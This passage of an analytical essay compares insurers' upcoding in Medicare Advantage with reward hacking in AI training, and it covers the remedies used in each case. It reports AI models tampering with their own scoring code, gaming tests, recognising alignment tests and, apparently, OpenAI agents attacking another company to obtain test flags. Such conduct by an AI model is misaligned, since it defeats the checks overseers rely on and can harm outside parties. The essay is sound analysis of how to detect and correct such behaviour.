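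The journal published the article with commentaries, several of which disagree with it. Bruce Burns, a psychologist, compares proxies with the rules of thumb people use for hard judgements, such as guessing how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. These rules can fail, but they don't get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because a person's memory has no goals that conflict with the person's own. In his view, proxies fail when a regulator uses them to impose its goals on agents who want something else, so the solution may be to align the goals instead of looking for a better proxy. This explanation fits insurers well but not the simple coding model, which can end up gaming its tests without having any goals.

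Jonathan Bartlett, a theoretical biologist, objects that John and colleagues confuse natural selection with deliberate choice. Someone with a goal can take a step that helps only later, whereas natural selection can favour only what is useful now. An insurer can spend money on doctors' practices for years before it earns anything from their coding. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form is closer to natural selection, since it strengthens only behaviour that has already been rewarded. But a model that writes out a plan before acting can also look ahead, so AI systems fall on both sides of Bartlett's distinction, and it doesn't neatly separate them from Medicare.

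A proxy can also fail without any feedback. Kapeller and colleagues give the example of scientific publishers, whose profit margins of 20 to 40 percent are a poor measure of their performance because they come partly from subsidies and researchers' unpaid work. Similarly, under-recording in traditional Medicare leads CMS to overpay an insurer that codes accurately, even if nobody at the insurer has ever looked at the payment formula. Some of the $22 billion may therefore fall outside John and colleagues' definition of proxy failure.

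José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that the problem lies in the goals, because no single measure can capture an abstract goal such as justice. Replacing one proxy with another therefore won't help much. Accurate payment mostly avoids this objection because it is a concrete goal, but "the welfare of enrollees" and "helpful advice" are too abstract to do so.

### Unmeasured tasks and incomplete contracts

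Economists have long studied similar problems between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent hired to do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this work to AI by treating a reward function as an incomplete contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Engineers who write reward functions face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". CMS's payment formula has the same kind of gaps. For example, it pays for a diagnosis whether or not anybody treats the illness.

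They also draw on a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) about agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. The principal may then do better to weaken the reward or pay a fixed salary, as many schools do to keep teachers from spending all their time on test preparation.

In an invented example, a nurse has 10 hours a week to divide between recording diagnoses and treating patients, and *h* hours spent on either task produce 10√*h* units of value. On a fixed salary, she does the most good by spending five hours on each, which produces about 44.7 units. Her employer, who can measure only the recording, then offers her $3.33 for each hour she spends on it. If she values each unit as much as $1, her best choice is now nine hours of recording and one of treatment. The value of the recording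 rises from 22.4 to 30 units, but the total falls from 44.7 to 40.

The nurse hasn't lied or broken a rule, so this is a good model of an insurer that moves money from care to chart reviews. It also applies to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for helping traffic flow by making room for other drivers. Its designers may therefore have to reward speed less than they could.

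But the fixed salary has no good counterpart in training. The salaried nurse still treats patients because she cares about them or about keeping her job. If every action earns a model the same reward, the update rule multiplies all its probabilities by the same number, and rescaling them to sum to one cancels the change, so the model behaves as it did before.

Another remedy from economics is to "sell the firm" to the agent, who then keeps whatever the work earns. Medicare Advantage partly does this, since an insurer keeps what it saves on hospital bills. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the true human objective, but nobody knows how to write that down.

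Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Suppose you pay a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. She will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. An insurer is like the worker, because courts and regulators can hold it to terms that the payment formula leaves out.

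Many of today's language models would infer that the owner wants to keep the vase. METR found that models can disavow a trick in conversation and still use it in a task, so a model can infer the implied terms without following them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a "seemingly critical difference" between contracting and AI design. People come to a contract with their own aims, while an AI system's designer sets its goal, so in principle the system's goal should match the designer's. They add that the stated reward may differ from what the designer wants, and the system may then act against the designer. Still, that conflict begins with a mistake in the reward, whereas an insurer's interests conflict with Medicare's before anyone writes a payment formula.

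### Where the two cases differ

People who think that the causes differ usually start with this point about aims, but there are other differences too.

| Feature | An insurer | A trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | Its owners wanted profit already | Training creates or reshapes any aims it has |
| Knowledge of the designer's intent | Knows the rules and their purpose | Can game without it, though recent models often have it |
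| Available actions | Changes what goes into the measure | Can sometimes change the measure itself |
| Speed of adaptation | Months or years, often planned in advance | Sometimes hours, or a few training updates |
| Spread to other behaviour | Mostly follows the money | Can spread through shared parameters |

If CMS abolished risk adjustment, insurers would still want profit and would probably go back to avoiding sick people. The coding model need not have had any goal before reinforcement learning. It had already learned from a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of people who cheat on tests, and this may make some kinds of gaming easier to find. But a tendency to imitate cheats is very different from a lasting goal of getting high scores.

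The difference in knowledge between insurers and AI models has narrowed, since recent models often have accurate information about what their users want. But insurers clearly use their knowledge of the payment formula to game it, while a model's information about its users may play no part in its reward hacking.

An insurer can hire nurses, buy software or teach doctors a looser definition of dementia, but CMS calculates the risk scores. Some of the models METR tested interfered with the scoring code itself, as if an insurer had edited CMS's formula.

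The range of available actions affects how bad the results can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it depends largely on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Medicare's formula limits the gap for any one enrollee because it pays only for a fixed list of conditions. An agent with internet access has no such list, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company over a test score. It seems reasonable to expect a longer tail from agents like these, though nobody has measured it.

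Insurers took years to offset the last increase in the coding adjustment, while OpenAI's agents had an illegitimate way to get the right flags within hours. But CMS publishes its formula before the payment year begins, so insurers can prepare for a change before they earn anything from it. A model that learns only from its own rewards can't do that. OpenAI's o3 came close when it changed its behaviour after training on documents that described what graders reward.

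In Anthropic's experiments, learning to game tests led models to misbehave in other ways. There is no comparable evidence for insurers, and UnitedHealth's lawsuit accusing Team Health of upcoding suggests that UnitedHealth's own coding habits don't extend to bills it has to pay. Misconduct can spread inside a company, but it does so through managers and colleagues, who can refuse to go along with it.

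### What the analogy can support

Any two cases differ in countless ways, so a list of differences doesn't defeat an analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), separated the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. An analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features are the ones that produce the result in the familiar case. Paul Bartha's article on analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives much the same test, and adds that no critical difference can stop those features from producing the result in the new case.

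In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but orbiting and turning are not enough to produce life, so the argument remains weak even if one adds more similarities of this kind.

People who reason from Medicare Advantage to AI may infer that a proxy will be exploited. In Medicare, insurers exploit the proxy because payment rises with diagnoses, some ways of adding diagnoses improve neither patients' care nor accuracy, and insurers that profit from those methods use them again. The coding model's situation has the same features. Reward rises with test results, stored answers pass tests without solving problems, and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

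The two cases remain connected despite the difference in aims. Insurers want profit, so they do more chart reviews when the reviews raise their payments. In training, the update rule reinforces behaviour that earns higher reward, without requiring any desire for it. Either the profit motive or the update rule is enough to make the rewarded behaviour more common.

The conclusion should still be modest, because Kaiser Permanente's chart reviews removed conditions that raise payments about as often as they added them, and GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in OpenAI's test. The analogy supports expecting that a proxy under pressure will be exploited unless something prevents it, but it doesn't support any particular rate, so the 4 percent that coding adds to Medicare's payments can't be used to estimate how often a model will cheat.

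The analogy gives much weaker support to the inference that an AI system will come to want reward. Medicare's payment formula didn't make insurers want money, although they can easily look like systems that have come to want their reward. The inference depends on feedback on a proxy producing a desire for the proxy, and Medicare Advantage provides no example of that.

A better source for it would be a person whose motives changed while their work was being measured. An example would be a nurse who took her job to look after patients, received a bonus for every new diagnosis, and after ten years cared mainly about how many she recorded. John and colleagues warn that teachers and doctors under close measurement may lose motivation for the parts of their work that are hard to measure. That isn't quite the same as coming to value the score for its own sake, and a person's motives may change in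 ways that have little in common with updates to a model's parameters. The research on Medicare coding also tracks payments and diagnoses, not how years of bonuses affect the motives of the people who record the diagnoses.

None of this shows that AI systems won't come to want reward. Turner's argument and the o3 experiments bear directly on that question, and how informative they are doesn't depend on the comparison with Medicare Advantage.

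## Who corrects the payment formula when insurers exploit it?

Insurers will seek profit whatever Medicare pays for, so reducing gaming requires making it less profitable. Congress, CMS, the Justice Department and whistleblowers have all tried to do this. Some of their corrections barely affect the reward for finding one more diagnosis, while others remove it for a particular illness or type of record.

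### The flat cut

In a law signed in 2006, Congress told the government to study differences in coding and adjust for them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), from a lawsuit over Medicare audits, says that CMS first cut Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2010, by 3.41 percent, which CMS called conservative. According to the brief, Congress later set a minimum cut, which has been 5.9 percent since 2019.

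By a rough calculation, the $615 billion in payments for 2026 would be about $39 billion higher without the cut. But the cut does little to discourage insurers from looking for diagnoses. It lowers the payment for the diagnosis in the earlier example from $3,336 to $3,140. Suppose an insurer spends $30 on each chart review and finds such a diagnosis in one chart out of ten. Each diagnosis then costs $300 to find. The profit on it would be $3,036 without the cut and is still $2,840 with it, so the insurer will keep searching. To make the search unprofitable, CMS would have to cut scores by more than 91 percent, which would also take away that share of the money for everyone's ordinary care.

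An engineer who multiplies every reward by the same positive number has the same problem. If policy π earns more than policy π′, then for any c > 0

c × J(π) > c × J(π′)

so the best policy stays the best. The coding model in the earlier example earned 0.4 for honest work and 0.9 for gaming its tests. Cutting both by 5.9 percent gives 0.376 and 0.847, and gaming still passes 50 percent of attempts on the tenth update.

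Insurers differ from the model in one way. The cut doesn't reduce the cost of a chart review, so reviews that barely paid for themselves are no longer worthwhile. At $30 a chart, the break-even point moves from one new diagnosis in 111 charts to one in 105, which is a very small deterrent.

The cut is also the same for every insurer, although their coding varies widely. The table applies the cut to the range of coding intensity MedPAC found among the ten largest insurers in 2024, and to the average MedPAC projected for 2026. "Accurate payment" means what Medicare would pay if the insurer's coding matched traditional Medicare's.

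| Coding compared with traditional Medicare | Payment after the 5.9 percent cut |
|---|---|
| 8 percent below | 13.4 percent too low |
| The same | 5.9 percent too low |
| 10.3 percent above (the average) | 3.8 percent too high |
| 20 percent above | 12.9 percent too high |

Because of the cut to risk scores, an insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does would have to raise its scores by 6.3 percent to be paid accurately. The cut therefore gives insurers that code lightly a reason to record more diagnoses.

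CMS could cut payments by more than the minimum the law sets. But even if it raised the cut every year to match the industry's average coding, each insurer would still profit from its own extra coding and lose money when others coded more. An insurer with 1 percent of enrollees that raised its scores by 10 percent would raise the average by only 0.1 percent and keep nearly all of the gain. With the same increase, UnitedHealth, which has 29 percent of enrollees, would raise the average by 2.9 percent and keep about seven of its ten points.

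### Taking diagnoses off the list

CMS changed how much it pays for individual diagnoses by introducing a new risk model, V28. It calculated one-third of each risk score with V28 in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. The payment for the roughly 2,000 codes that CMS dropped fell to zero, so an insurer can't profit from searching for them, however cheap the search is.

Under V28, CMS still pays insurers more when they record diabetes, but the diabetes category no longer pays extra for a more serious form. Under the previous model, uncomplicated diabetes had a weight of 0.105 for a typical older person living at home, and diabetes with complications had a weight of 0.302. On a base rate of $12,000, a note connecting a patient's diabetes to a kidney or nerve problem was worth another $2,364 before corrections. V28 gives both forms a weight of 0.166.

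This makes payment less accurate in one respect, because people with complications do cost more. An insurer that enrolls many of them will now receive too little for their diabetes and has slightly more reason to avoid them. CMS introduced risk adjustment to remove that kind of incentive, so it can't make all the weights equal without defeating the formula's purpose.

A change like this can directly affect behaviour, as the use of QuantaFlo shows. UnitedHealth's nurses used this artery-screening device on home visits, clipping a sensor to the patient's fingers and toes to compare the blood flow. A poor result can lead to a diagnosis of peripheral artery disease in someone who has never noticed a symptom. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, concluded in 2018 that it had too little evidence to judge whether screening people without symptoms does more good than harm.

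Before V28, Medicare paid insurers for diagnoses of peripheral artery disease without complications, in the vascular disease category that was worth $3,620 in MedPAC's example. V28 ended those payments, and UnitedHealth then stopped using QuantaFlo, a device that tests for the disease. Revenue at Semler Scientific, which makes QuantaFlo, fell from about $68 million in 2023 to $56 million in 2024, the first year of the phase-in. The timing is hard to explain if insurers were buying the tests mainly for their medical value.

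MedPAC estimates that coding added about 10 percent to payments in 2022 and will add only about 4 percent in 2026, which suggests that V28 also worked on a larger scale.

The improvement may not last. Coding also added about 4 percent in 2019, and three years later it added 10 percent. At the slower growth of 0.7 points a year that MedPAC found more recently under the old model, the same rise would take almost nine years. Nobody knows which pace to expect under V28, because insurers have only just begun working with the full version.

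### Refusing unlinked records

Starting in 2027, CMS will stop counting most unlinked chart review records in its payment formula. In 2017, insurers received $2.7 billion for diagnoses that came only from chart reviews and had no link to any treatment, according to an inspector general's finding cited by the U.S. Department of Justice.

When CMS proposed the exclusion in January 2026, its actuaries predicted savings of more than $7 billion in 2027, Healthcare Dive reported. That is nearly a third of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026. The final rule may save less because it has an exception for people who switch from one Medicare Advantage insurer to another. CMS may have made the exception because the new insurer has no visits of its own from the previous year to link a diagnosis to. But an insurer can still make money by searching the old charts of customers it wins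 from competitors.

CMS (2026) expects the rule to affect some insurers much more than others. In Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments*, the researcher David Meyers says that UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana use chart reviews heavily and that most smaller insurers hardly use them. Meyers also points out that insurers have other ways to upcode.

Healthcare Dive probably overstated the policy's effect when it wrote that the policy would eliminate the financial motivation to mine charts for diagnoses. A reviewer who finds a diagnosis in the notes from a particular visit can still link it to that visit, and an insurer that finds a clue in an old chart can send a nurse to the patient's home to confirm it. The rule also doesn't exclude conditions that appear only on a health risk assessment. The policy raises the cost of getting paid for a diagnosis found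 in an old note, which should make some searches unprofitable, but nobody can measure how insurers respond until they have submitted their data for 2027.

### The update that CMS dropped

In the same January proposal, CMS planned to use newer data to re-estimate V28's weights, which come from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. Together with normalization, this would have lowered average payments by 3.3 percent. Because of this reduction and the new rule on chart reviews, payments would have risen by less than a tenth of a percent in 2027, far less than insurers expected. KFF Health News reported that the share prices of UnitedHealth and Humana fell sharply and that industry groups threatened cuts in services for older people.

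In April, CMS kept the existing weights, and the average increase became 2.48 percent, or more than $13 billion. CMS explained only that it had considered the 2024 model's impact so far and would evaluate public feedback before making future updates. In *CMS Abandons Efforts to Rein in Medicare Costs*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, classifies the January plan as reducing overpayments and the April plan as increasing them.

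Part of the change came from an updated forecast of medical costs, not from lobbying. CMS revised the forecast mainly because it now had spending data from the last quarter of 2025, which it lacked in January. It also kept most of the chart review rule, although that will cost some large insurers a lot of money. The decision to drop the new weights looks more like a concession, since newer data would normally be a reason to update a model.

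### How RADV audits recover money

Changing the formula affects future payments, while a RADV audit lets CMS recover past payments for diagnoses that the medical record doesn't support. CMS has estimated these unsupported payments at more than $10 billion a year, a figure the U.S. Department of Justice uses in its brief. This estimate isn't comparable with MedPAC's $22 billion, which includes payments for many supported diagnoses.

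An audit covers one contract between CMS and an insurer. CMS picks a sample of enrollees, the insurer sends their medical records, and CMS's coders check whether the records support the diagnoses. For many years CMS recovered only the overpayments for people in the sample. In 2010 it proposed extrapolating from the sample to estimate the overpayment for the entire contract.

Suppose a contract covers 50,000 people, and CMS finds an average overpayment of $400 among a random sample of 201. Without extrapolation, the insurer repays $80,400. With it, the estimate is $20 million. A sample of 201 can easily give a misleading average, however, so a method that CMS published in 2012 would have demanded only the low end of a 99 percent confidence interval:

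repayment = enrollees × (average overpayment − 2.576 × standard deviation ÷ √sample size)

If the overpayments have a standard deviation of $1,500, the insurer owes about $6.4 million. A larger sample would narrow the interval and raise the amount owed, but CMS would have to pay people to read more charts.

The audits for 2011 to 2013 show how much extrapolation matters. Records that reporters obtained through a lawsuit showed about $12 million in net overpayments among the 18,090 people sampled. *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (Fiedler, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which supports the government in the audit lawsuit, gives the extrapolated total as an estimated $683.2 million. CMS had spent about $150 million on these audits, but by 2023 it had finalized none of them and recovered none of the $683.2 million.

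Extrapolation also reduces what an insurer can expect to gain from an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,140. In the invented contract, each enrollee has a 0.4 percent chance of being in the sample. If the insurer knows that CMS will audit the contract, it can expect to repay about $13 without extrapolation and all $3,140 with full extrapolation.

Even then, an audit only takes back the gain, so if CMS audits one contract in ten, an insurer still keeps an average of $2,826 for each unsupported diagnosis. In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all roughly 550 eligible contracts every year instead of about 60, and would increase its staff of coders from 40 to about 2,000. This would have made repayment far more likely, but CMS was still fighting in court over how much it could demand.

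### The dispute over the fee-for-service adjuster

The dispute is over the fee-for-service adjuster, which CMS announced in 2012 as part of its method for extrapolating. CMS would estimate how often diagnoses in traditional Medicare lack support in the medical record, and an insurer would repay only for errors above that rate. Avalere Health's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV* (2022), which an insurers' advocacy group published, justifies the adjuster by noting that CMS checks insurers' diagnoses against medical records but calculates the payment weights from traditional Medicare claims, which follow a different documentation standard.

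Suppose an illness adds $3,000 a year to a person's costs, but a tenth of the people coded with it in traditional Medicare don't have it. Because those people cost less, CMS's regression sets the payment for the illness at only about $2,700. An insurer that reports 100 cases, ten of them also mistakes, receives $270,000, which is what its 90 real patients add to its costs. If an audit takes back the money for the ten mistakes, the insurer is left with $243,000, or $27,000 too little. With the adjuster, which allows for the error rate in traditional Medicare, the insurer would owe nothing. An insurer with 25 mistakes would have to repay for 15 of them.

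So the insurers have a point about the weights. But the example includes only false codes, and doctors in traditional Medicare also leave out true ones. In the earlier example of under-recording, those omissions led Medicare to overpay an accurate insurer by about 2.5 percent. An adjuster that compensates insurers for false codes but ignores missing ones is as one-sided as a chart review that only adds codes. It would also let an insurer with unusually good records become more careless without owing anything until its error rate exceeded traditional Medicare's.

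A 2018 CMS study found that these errors had no systematic effect on payment, a finding the industry disputed. The U.S. Department of Justice now argues instead that audits enforce the rule on medical records and are the wrong place to fix payment rates. This division of work seems right, though the argument would be more convincing if CMS updated the rates regularly.

### Humana's lawsuit and the new proposal

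CMS never used the adjuster in an audit. It proposed abandoning the adjuster in November 2018 and did so just over four years later in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023), a rule that also introduced extrapolation for payment years from 2018 on. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*, the expected recovery was $4.7 billion, and Humana may have had the most to lose of the major insurers, up to $900 million, or 17 percent of its 2023 earnings.

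Humana sued in Texas, arguing that CMS had no good reason to drop the adjuster, had applied the rule to past years, and had changed its reasoning without giving the public a chance to comment (Mondaq, *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications*). In September 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor struck down the rule on the last ground alone.

In 2018, CMS argued that an adjuster would be unfair because it would help only the insurers that CMS audited. In 2023, it argued instead that the law's requirement of "actuarial equivalence", meaning that payments should match expected costs in traditional Medicare, doesn't apply to audits. O'Connor ruled that insurers had received no meaningful notice of this new argument. He wrote that they could face "enormous unforeseen costs", as quoted by Healthcare Dive. He did not decide whether insurers are entitled to an adjuster.

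The government appealed in November 2025. It argues that the proposed and final rules were the same on the point that mattered, because neither included an adjuster, and that an agency should be able to improve its reasons after reading comments. America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP, 2026), a trade group, answers that the public couldn't comment on a legal conclusion CMS hadn't announced. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, scheduled oral argument for October 5 and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

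Meanwhile, CMS started again on November 16, 2026, when it proposed new changes to RADV audits. It estimates that the changes could collect an average of about $9 billion per payment year, and it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The changes are part of a wider anti-fraud package that CMS expects to save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

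A new round of comments lets CMS explain its legal reasoning in advance, which would avoid the problem that defeated the 2023 rule. Humana could still raise its other two objections, because no court has decided them. The $9 billion also looks optimistic for an audit programme that has spent so long in disputes, especially as it would be most of the roughly $10 billion CMS thinks it overpays each year for unsupported diagnoses.

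### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act provides the penalty that RADV lacks. A company that knowingly submits a false claim to the government owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. If the penalty for an unsupported diagnosis were three times $3,140, an insurer would expect to lose money whenever its chance of having to pay was more than one in three.

Liability then depends on what the company knew. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so an insurer can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warnings. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that courts should consider what a defendant actually believed, even if its lawyers later find a reasonable interpretation of the rules that would excuse it. Internal emails and training materials are therefore important evidence, and the inspector general's guidance on AI prompts could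 matter in court even though it is voluntary.

But an honest mistake isn't fraud, and an accurate diagnosis isn't false just because nobody treats the illness. The Act works best against invented diagnoses and against insurers that keep the money after learning that a code is wrong. It can do much less about diagnoses that are true but irrelevant to the patient's care, which best fit the definition of specification gaming.

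Outsiders rarely know what a company knew, so the False Claims Act pays insiders to report it. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Justice Department can take over the case or leave the employee to pursue it alone.

Insurers settled several large cases in 2026. Kaiser Permanente's affiliates paid $556 million in January and Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million in March, as Fiedler and colleagues note. The government had alleged that Kaiser pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records long after their visits. Kaiser's chart reviews removed codes about as often as they added them, so they would not have revealed the alleged pressure.

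In August, the Florida medical group The Villages Health agreed to a $542 million settlement. The Justice Department said the group had fabricated diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). Humana bought the group only in 2025, so its ownership doesn't show that Humana took part.

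The three settlements total about $1.2 billion and cover many years of conduct. By comparison, MedPAC estimates that coding intensity added $233 billion to payments between 2007 and 2026. Much of that money went to insurers for diagnoses that no court would find false.

The government has had less success against UnitedHealth. In 2017 the Justice Department joined Benjamin Poehling's lawsuit over the company's chart reviews, which only added codes, and alleged that UnitedHealth had kept more than $2 billion in overpayments. In March 2025 a special master appointed by the court to examine the evidence recommended that the judge, who makes the final decision, rule in the company's favour.

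The special master found that the government hadn't proved the codes were false. When UnitedHealth's reviewers read a chart and didn't list a diagnosis that a doctor had already reported, the government treated the omission as evidence that the diagnosis lacked support. But the reviewers could have overlooked a diagnosis that the records supported, and somebody would have had to check the charts to rule that out. One-way chart reviews may therefore be profitable and hard to punish, because an insurer that never checks a code produces little proof that the code is wrong.

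UnitedHealth also sued over a 2014 CMS rule on how insurers must return money for diagnoses they discover to be unsupported. It won in 2018, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. The appeals court rejected an argument about actuarial equivalence similar to the one insurers now make about audits, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

### Replacing diagnosis-based scores

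Correa and Patil expect insurers to keep adapting as long as Medicare pays them according to diagnoses they report themselves. The growth in coding after 2019 and UnitedHealth's ability to look for new opportunities when CMS dropped a large group of codes both support this prediction. Still, patches can work. Insurers lost interest in artery screening when the payment stopped, and V28 seems to have removed a large part of the gap. But each patch covers only particular codes or records, and insurers can look for profitable ones anywhere else in the formula.

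CMS has shown some interest in a deeper change. The American Hospital Association's *CMS proposes 2027 Medicare Advantage Part D policies* (2025) reports that CMS left the risk model unchanged in a November 2025 proposal but asked the public how to improve risk adjustment. In April 2026, CMS said it wanted a simple system in which insurers of any size could compete and payments accurately reflected patients' health.

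A bill from Senators Bill Cassidy and Jeff Merkley, the No UPCODE Act, would keep diagnoses but use two years of them, and would exclude those found only in chart reviews or health risk assessments. Using two years should particularly help traditional Medicare's records. If a doctor there has a 70 percent chance of writing down a chronic illness in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of recording it at least once in two years is

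1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 91 percent

If diagnoses were counted over two years instead of one, an insurer that records 95 percent of them in a year would reach 99.75 percent, while a recording rate of 70 percent would rise to 91 percent. The gap would shrink from 25 points to less than nine. This would reduce the overpayment that comes from doctors' omissions, but insurers would still be paid for false diagnoses, possibly for longer.

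CMS could also cut each insurer's payments according to that insurer's own coding. If it knew that one insurer inflated scores by 20 percent, it could divide that insurer's scores by 1.20. Inflating them further would then earn nothing, which would fix the main weakness of the flat cut. But CMS would have to know how sick each insurer's enrollees really are, and an insurer that attracts sicker people would surely sue if CMS mistook their illness for coding.

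J. Michael McWilliams, a Harvard health policy researcher who signed the brief with Fiedler, has worked with colleagues on using patient surveys instead. An insurer can't easily raise its payment by searching old charts if the payment depends on how enrollees describe their own health. But surveys reach only a sample of people, so they work better for setting an average payment for a large group than a payment for each person. An insurer might also learn which customers tend to rate their health poorly, or encourage customers to give poor ratings.

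The surest way to stop diagnoses from affecting payment would be to reimburse insurers for what they spend. Insurers would then have little reason to find extra diagnoses, but also little reason to prevent an unnecessary hospital stay. Mixing fixed payments with reimbursement would weaken both incentives. If Medicare based half of an insurer's payment on spending, the diagnosis worth $3,140 would be worth $1,570, but the insurer would also keep only half of what it saved by avoiding a $25,000 hospital stay.

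Insurers could game any of these alternatives, but the alternatives differ in how much of the measure insurers control. Insurers now employ or pay many of the people who record diagnoses, and they can search the records later. Surveys would take away much of that control. So would estimating health from prescriptions or laboratory results, although insurers might then have a reason to encourage more prescriptions and tests.

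### Correction that insurers can contest

The people who correct Medicare's payment formula mostly work outside the insurers. MedPAC measures the problem but can only advise Congress. Whistleblowers and reporters uncover documents, auditors and prosecutors try to recover money, and judges decide whether they may. These people have different powers and often need one another. For example, an economist can show that a county's risk scores rose too much but can't find the emails that explain why.

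The process is slow. In 2010, CMS proposed extrapolating from audits, and in November 2026 it was still trying to establish a lasting rule. In that time, an insurer could adopt a coding practice, profit from it and replace it with another before CMS recovered anything.

Policy can also change direction within months. In April 2026 CMS expanded the bonuses it pays insurers for high quality ratings, and CRFB puts the cost at $18 billion over a decade. In November CMS proposed changes to the ratings that would cut payments by more than $100 billion over a decade. Pifer Parduhn (2026) described litigation as all but certain in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*. Insurers have good reason to sue even if they expect to lose, because delaying the cut by a year could save them billions.

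Medicare would not necessarily be better off if insurers couldn't challenge the government. Humana had a reasonable argument about the payment weights, and the special master found a serious gap in the government's evidence against UnitedHealth. A regulator that didn't have to answer such objections could correct gaming much faster, but it could also take money from insurers whose diagnoses were accurate, and they might then raise premiums or avoid sick people.

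## What corrects an AI system that games its reward?

A developer can change how its model makes decisions, which CMS can't do to an insurer. The developer can also fix the reward, test the model on new problems, watch it work, or alter its instructions during training. Some of these measures remove the gaming, while others only reveal it or limit the damage.

### Repairing the reward

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the shortcut. In the earlier example, the coding model gamed its tests in 99.6 percent of attempts after 20 updates, because gaming earned 0.9 and honest work earned 0.4. If the engineers fix the tests so that gaming earns nothing, each further update multiplies the odds of gaming by exp(0 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67. Gaming falls below 50 percent after 14 updates and is back to 1 percent after 25.

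Fixing the tests corrects the model only if the engineers keep training it. If they leave its parameters unchanged, it will keep attempting the same exploit and failing.

Engineers rarely catch every trick, but they may not need to. Suppose an uncaught gaming attempt earns a reward of 0.9, and the repaired tests catch a share *d* of attempts and give those no reward. Gaming then earns 0.9 × (1 − *d*) on average, and it becomes rarer only if this average is less than honest work earns.

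| Average reward for honest work | Share of gaming the tests must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | more than 11% |
| 0.4 | more than 56% |
| 0.1 | more than 89% |
| 0 (an impossible task) | even 100% is not enough |

On an impossible task, honest work and detected gaming both earn no reward, so training does not favor honesty. Engineers would have to penalize gaming or remove the task. Finding such tasks is therefore part of repairing a reward. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outside groups that test AI models, lists common faults, including missing files, incorrect answer keys and a project history that contains the solution. In training, faults like these would reward a model for looking for the solution instead of working it out.

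CMS made a similar repair with V28, and insurers could respond by looking for other codes. A model with a narrow habit of storing answers won't look for another weakness, but a model that reasons about its grader might. Højmark and colleagues point out that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can look identical during grading. Training against misbehaviour may then change only what the model believes the grader rewards.

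### Testing on new problems

New tests can expose a shortcut even if the engineers don't know what it is. A shortcut that gives the right answer for 90 percent of new inputs has a 12 percent chance of passing all of 20 new tests (0.9²⁰) and about a 0.5 percent chance of passing all of 50.

The new tests are a fair check only while they stay out of training. If the engineers reward the model for passing them, the tests become part of the proxy, and the engineers need another set.

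Hidden tests also miss some kinds of gaming. A model that tampers with the scoring program can pass any test, so someone has to check how it got its results. METR did this when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

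OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, because a model may have seen public ones in training or may find the answers online. But a model can recognise a test without having seen its questions. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

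Medicare has no good equivalent of a hidden test. A RADV auditor has to rely on medical records that may come from doctors the insurer employs or pays. Patient surveys would be closer to a hidden test.

### Watching the model work

Monitoring means having people or software examine a model's actions, and often its chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. It can catch a model that gets the right result by an unacceptable method.

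After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to cover all activity by its most capable research models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It trains these models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes its safeguards from training to public release.

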